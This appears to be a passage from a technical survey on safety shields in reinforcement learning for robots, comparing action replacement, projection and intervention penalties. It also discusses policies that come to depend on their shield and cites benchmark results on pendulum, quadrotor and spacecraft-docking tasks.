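All three methods prevented every violation, while policies without protection still had some on the quadrotor task late in training. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned the highest reward on the quadrotor and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Projection also puts the robot at the edge of the safe set, where a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave very few safe actions. Masking worked well with a short list of possible actions. For continuous actions, the version tested requires the safe actions to form a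 box with the same centre as the full range, which makes it overcautious.

Penalising interventions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. It even beat the average of the policies trained without protection, and a constant penalty was enough. Storing the executed action helped projection on the quadrotor but harmed replacement, probably because replacement usually changes the policy's action more than projection does.

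The harm was clearest with PPO. On the pendulum, when PPO policies with a fixed list of actions trained on executed actions under projection, the filter still had to correct 28% of their steps after training, compared with none when they trained with a penalty instead. TD3 policies needed no corrections either way. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend penalties where possible, and training on executed actions only for off-policy algorithms. Both tasks involve staying near a point, so the ranking of the three methods may not carry over to a robot crossing a room.

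*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a penalty helps with projection. In the wall example, the largest safe acceleration is about 0.9 m/s². Projection turns proposals of 1 m/s² and 3 m/s² into the same action, so both earn the same reward, and the policy gets no information about which was closer to being safe. The researchers call this action aliasing. A penalty proportional to the correction makes the rewards differ, because the corrections are 0.1 and 2.1 m/s².

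Aliasing does more harm when the projection is built into the network as its final layer. Training then calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. For any proposal above 0.9 m/s², the executed action doesn't change, so the network gets no signal to improve. If the filter is part of the environment instead, the critic has to learn the filter's effect from experience, and its approximation may still give the policy some direction. Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues confirmed this difference, but with a suitable extra penalty, the built-in version matched or outperformed the other across a range of tasks.

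### Policies that rely on the shield

A policy that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. If the reward favours reaching the wall quickly, a policy that always accelerates can do well because the shield brakes in time, but without the shield that policy would crash the robot at full speed.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested for this directly. They trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, and evaluated each with the shield on and off. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The shield enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft approached.

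The table shows the success rates of policies trained with PPO behind a shield that simulates its backup policy, as model predictive shielding does.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
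| Docking, three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Without a penalty, success in two-dimensional docking fell by 58 percentage points when Hamilton and colleagues switched the shield off. With a penalty it fell by 27, so the penalty reduced dependence on the shield but didn't remove it. Results varied widely between random seeds, and they conclude that whether a policy becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance. They did not test different sizes of penalty.

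Success rates can also hide a policy's dependence on its shield. In two-dimensional docking with another shield, which checked a precomputed safe set, policies trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the shield on and 83% with it off. But with it off, the spacecraft broke its speed limits on about 155 of 230 steps per run. Policies trained with a penalty broke them on about one step in 565 and succeeded in 89% of runs. To find out whether a policy depends on its shield, a designer should test it with the shield off in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and count violations as well as successes.

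Storing executed actions again failed with PPO. In two-dimensional docking with the precomputed set, the shield overrode the PPO policies at nearly every step, and the spacecraft never docked. On the pendulum, the shield intervened on 28 of 200 steps, and without it the pendulum left the permitted range after about 65 steps. With SAC, storing executed actions produced policies that almost never triggered the shield on the pendulum task and kept the pendulum up just as well without it. SAC did poorly at docking in general, possibly because the rewards had been chosen for PPO.

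Hamilton and colleagues found that shields that replaced the action at the last moment produced better policies than shields that made small corrections earlier. They suggest that late intervention lets the policy explore more and gather more varied experience. This result and the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues together favour replacing actions during training, although neither study included navigation among obstacles.

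Training without a shield, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit, produced the most consistently good policies across all the experiments. Training behind a shield with a penalty for interventions came next, and it often did better with PPO. The researchers recommend it whenever training itself has to be safe, for example on a real robot. In a simulator, a designer can compare both before choosing.

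### Training and operating with the same shield

If the shield will always be on, the learned policy doesn't have to be safe on its own. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot can then train without a safety term in its reward and still earn as much in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The proof treats the shield as part of the environment, and the result holds for a policy that is optimal in that shielded environment and operates behind the same shield.

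The shield doesn't change any action of a safe policy, so the best return with the shield is at least as high as the best return of any safe policy. It can't be higher, because the shielded robot takes only safe actions, whatever the policy outputs.

This requires a perfect shield, one that rejects an action only if no controller could guarantee safety afterwards. A model predictive shield also rejects actions after which its own backup policy would fail, even if another controller could keep the robot safe. For such a shield, the same reasoning implies only that training can reach the best return among policies that stay in recoverable states. If the backup policy only brakes, training cannot produce the fast swerve past the pillar. Oh and colleagues therefore advise using the most permissive shield available.

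The theorem also doesn't limit how long training takes. With a perfect shield, the choice of replacement action doesn't affect the best achievable return, since the policy can learn to propose the right action itself. The experiment with the two thick walls shows how much that choice can matter within 200,000 training steps. Oh and colleagues had no violations during training in their own tests on a standard set of simulated tasks, and final performance matched or exceeded that of policies trained without a filter.

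Penalizing interventions is compatible with this theory, but it can lead a policy that is still learning to choose a worse route. Suppose the earlier robot, which loses a point per step and earns 100 at the door, can get through the gap in 20 steps with 15 interventions or take a detour of 30 steps with none. Without a penalty, the gap earns 80 and the detour 70. If each intervention loses the robot another point, the gap earns only 65, and the policy may learn to take the detour. A better-trained policy would propose the braking itself. The shield accepts its backup policy's action in any recoverable state, so this policy would get through the gap without interventions and still earn 80.

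Two recent systems leave the penalty out. In *FAITH* (2026), the learned policy's reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts to interventions only because they change what happens to the robot. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because the policy then learns to avoid unnecessary interventions.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested removing both the shield and its penalty from training. Its policies choose both an action and how long to wait before the next decision, and longer waits are better because they need less communication. Removing both shortened the average wait from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.31 to 0.17 on a cart-pole and from 0.28 to 0.22 on a quadrotor. The cart-pole and the quadrotor also strayed two to three times as far from their targets. Hamilton and colleagues found no such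 general advantage for training with a shield, but the two studies made different comparisons. *Learning When to Act* removed the shield and the penalty together, so it doesn't show which mattered.

The theorem by Oh and colleagues also assumes that the shield stays the same throughout training. Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy alongside the learned one, so the set of accepted actions changes as both improve. A learned shield may get worse at recognizing danger once the policy has become good at avoiding it. *FAITH* therefore keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments and continues to train its filter on them. The filter is approximate, so the system has no safety guarantee in operation.

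A flaw in the shield is more dangerous when the policy relies on the shield, even if the shield is fixed and always on. In two-dimensional docking with the precomputed safe set, the shield intervened about 242 times per run for policies trained without a penalty and about once per run for policies trained with one. If a flaw in the shield's model let through one in 1,000 unsafe actions, at least one would get through in about 21% of runs without the training penalty and about 0.1% of runs with it.
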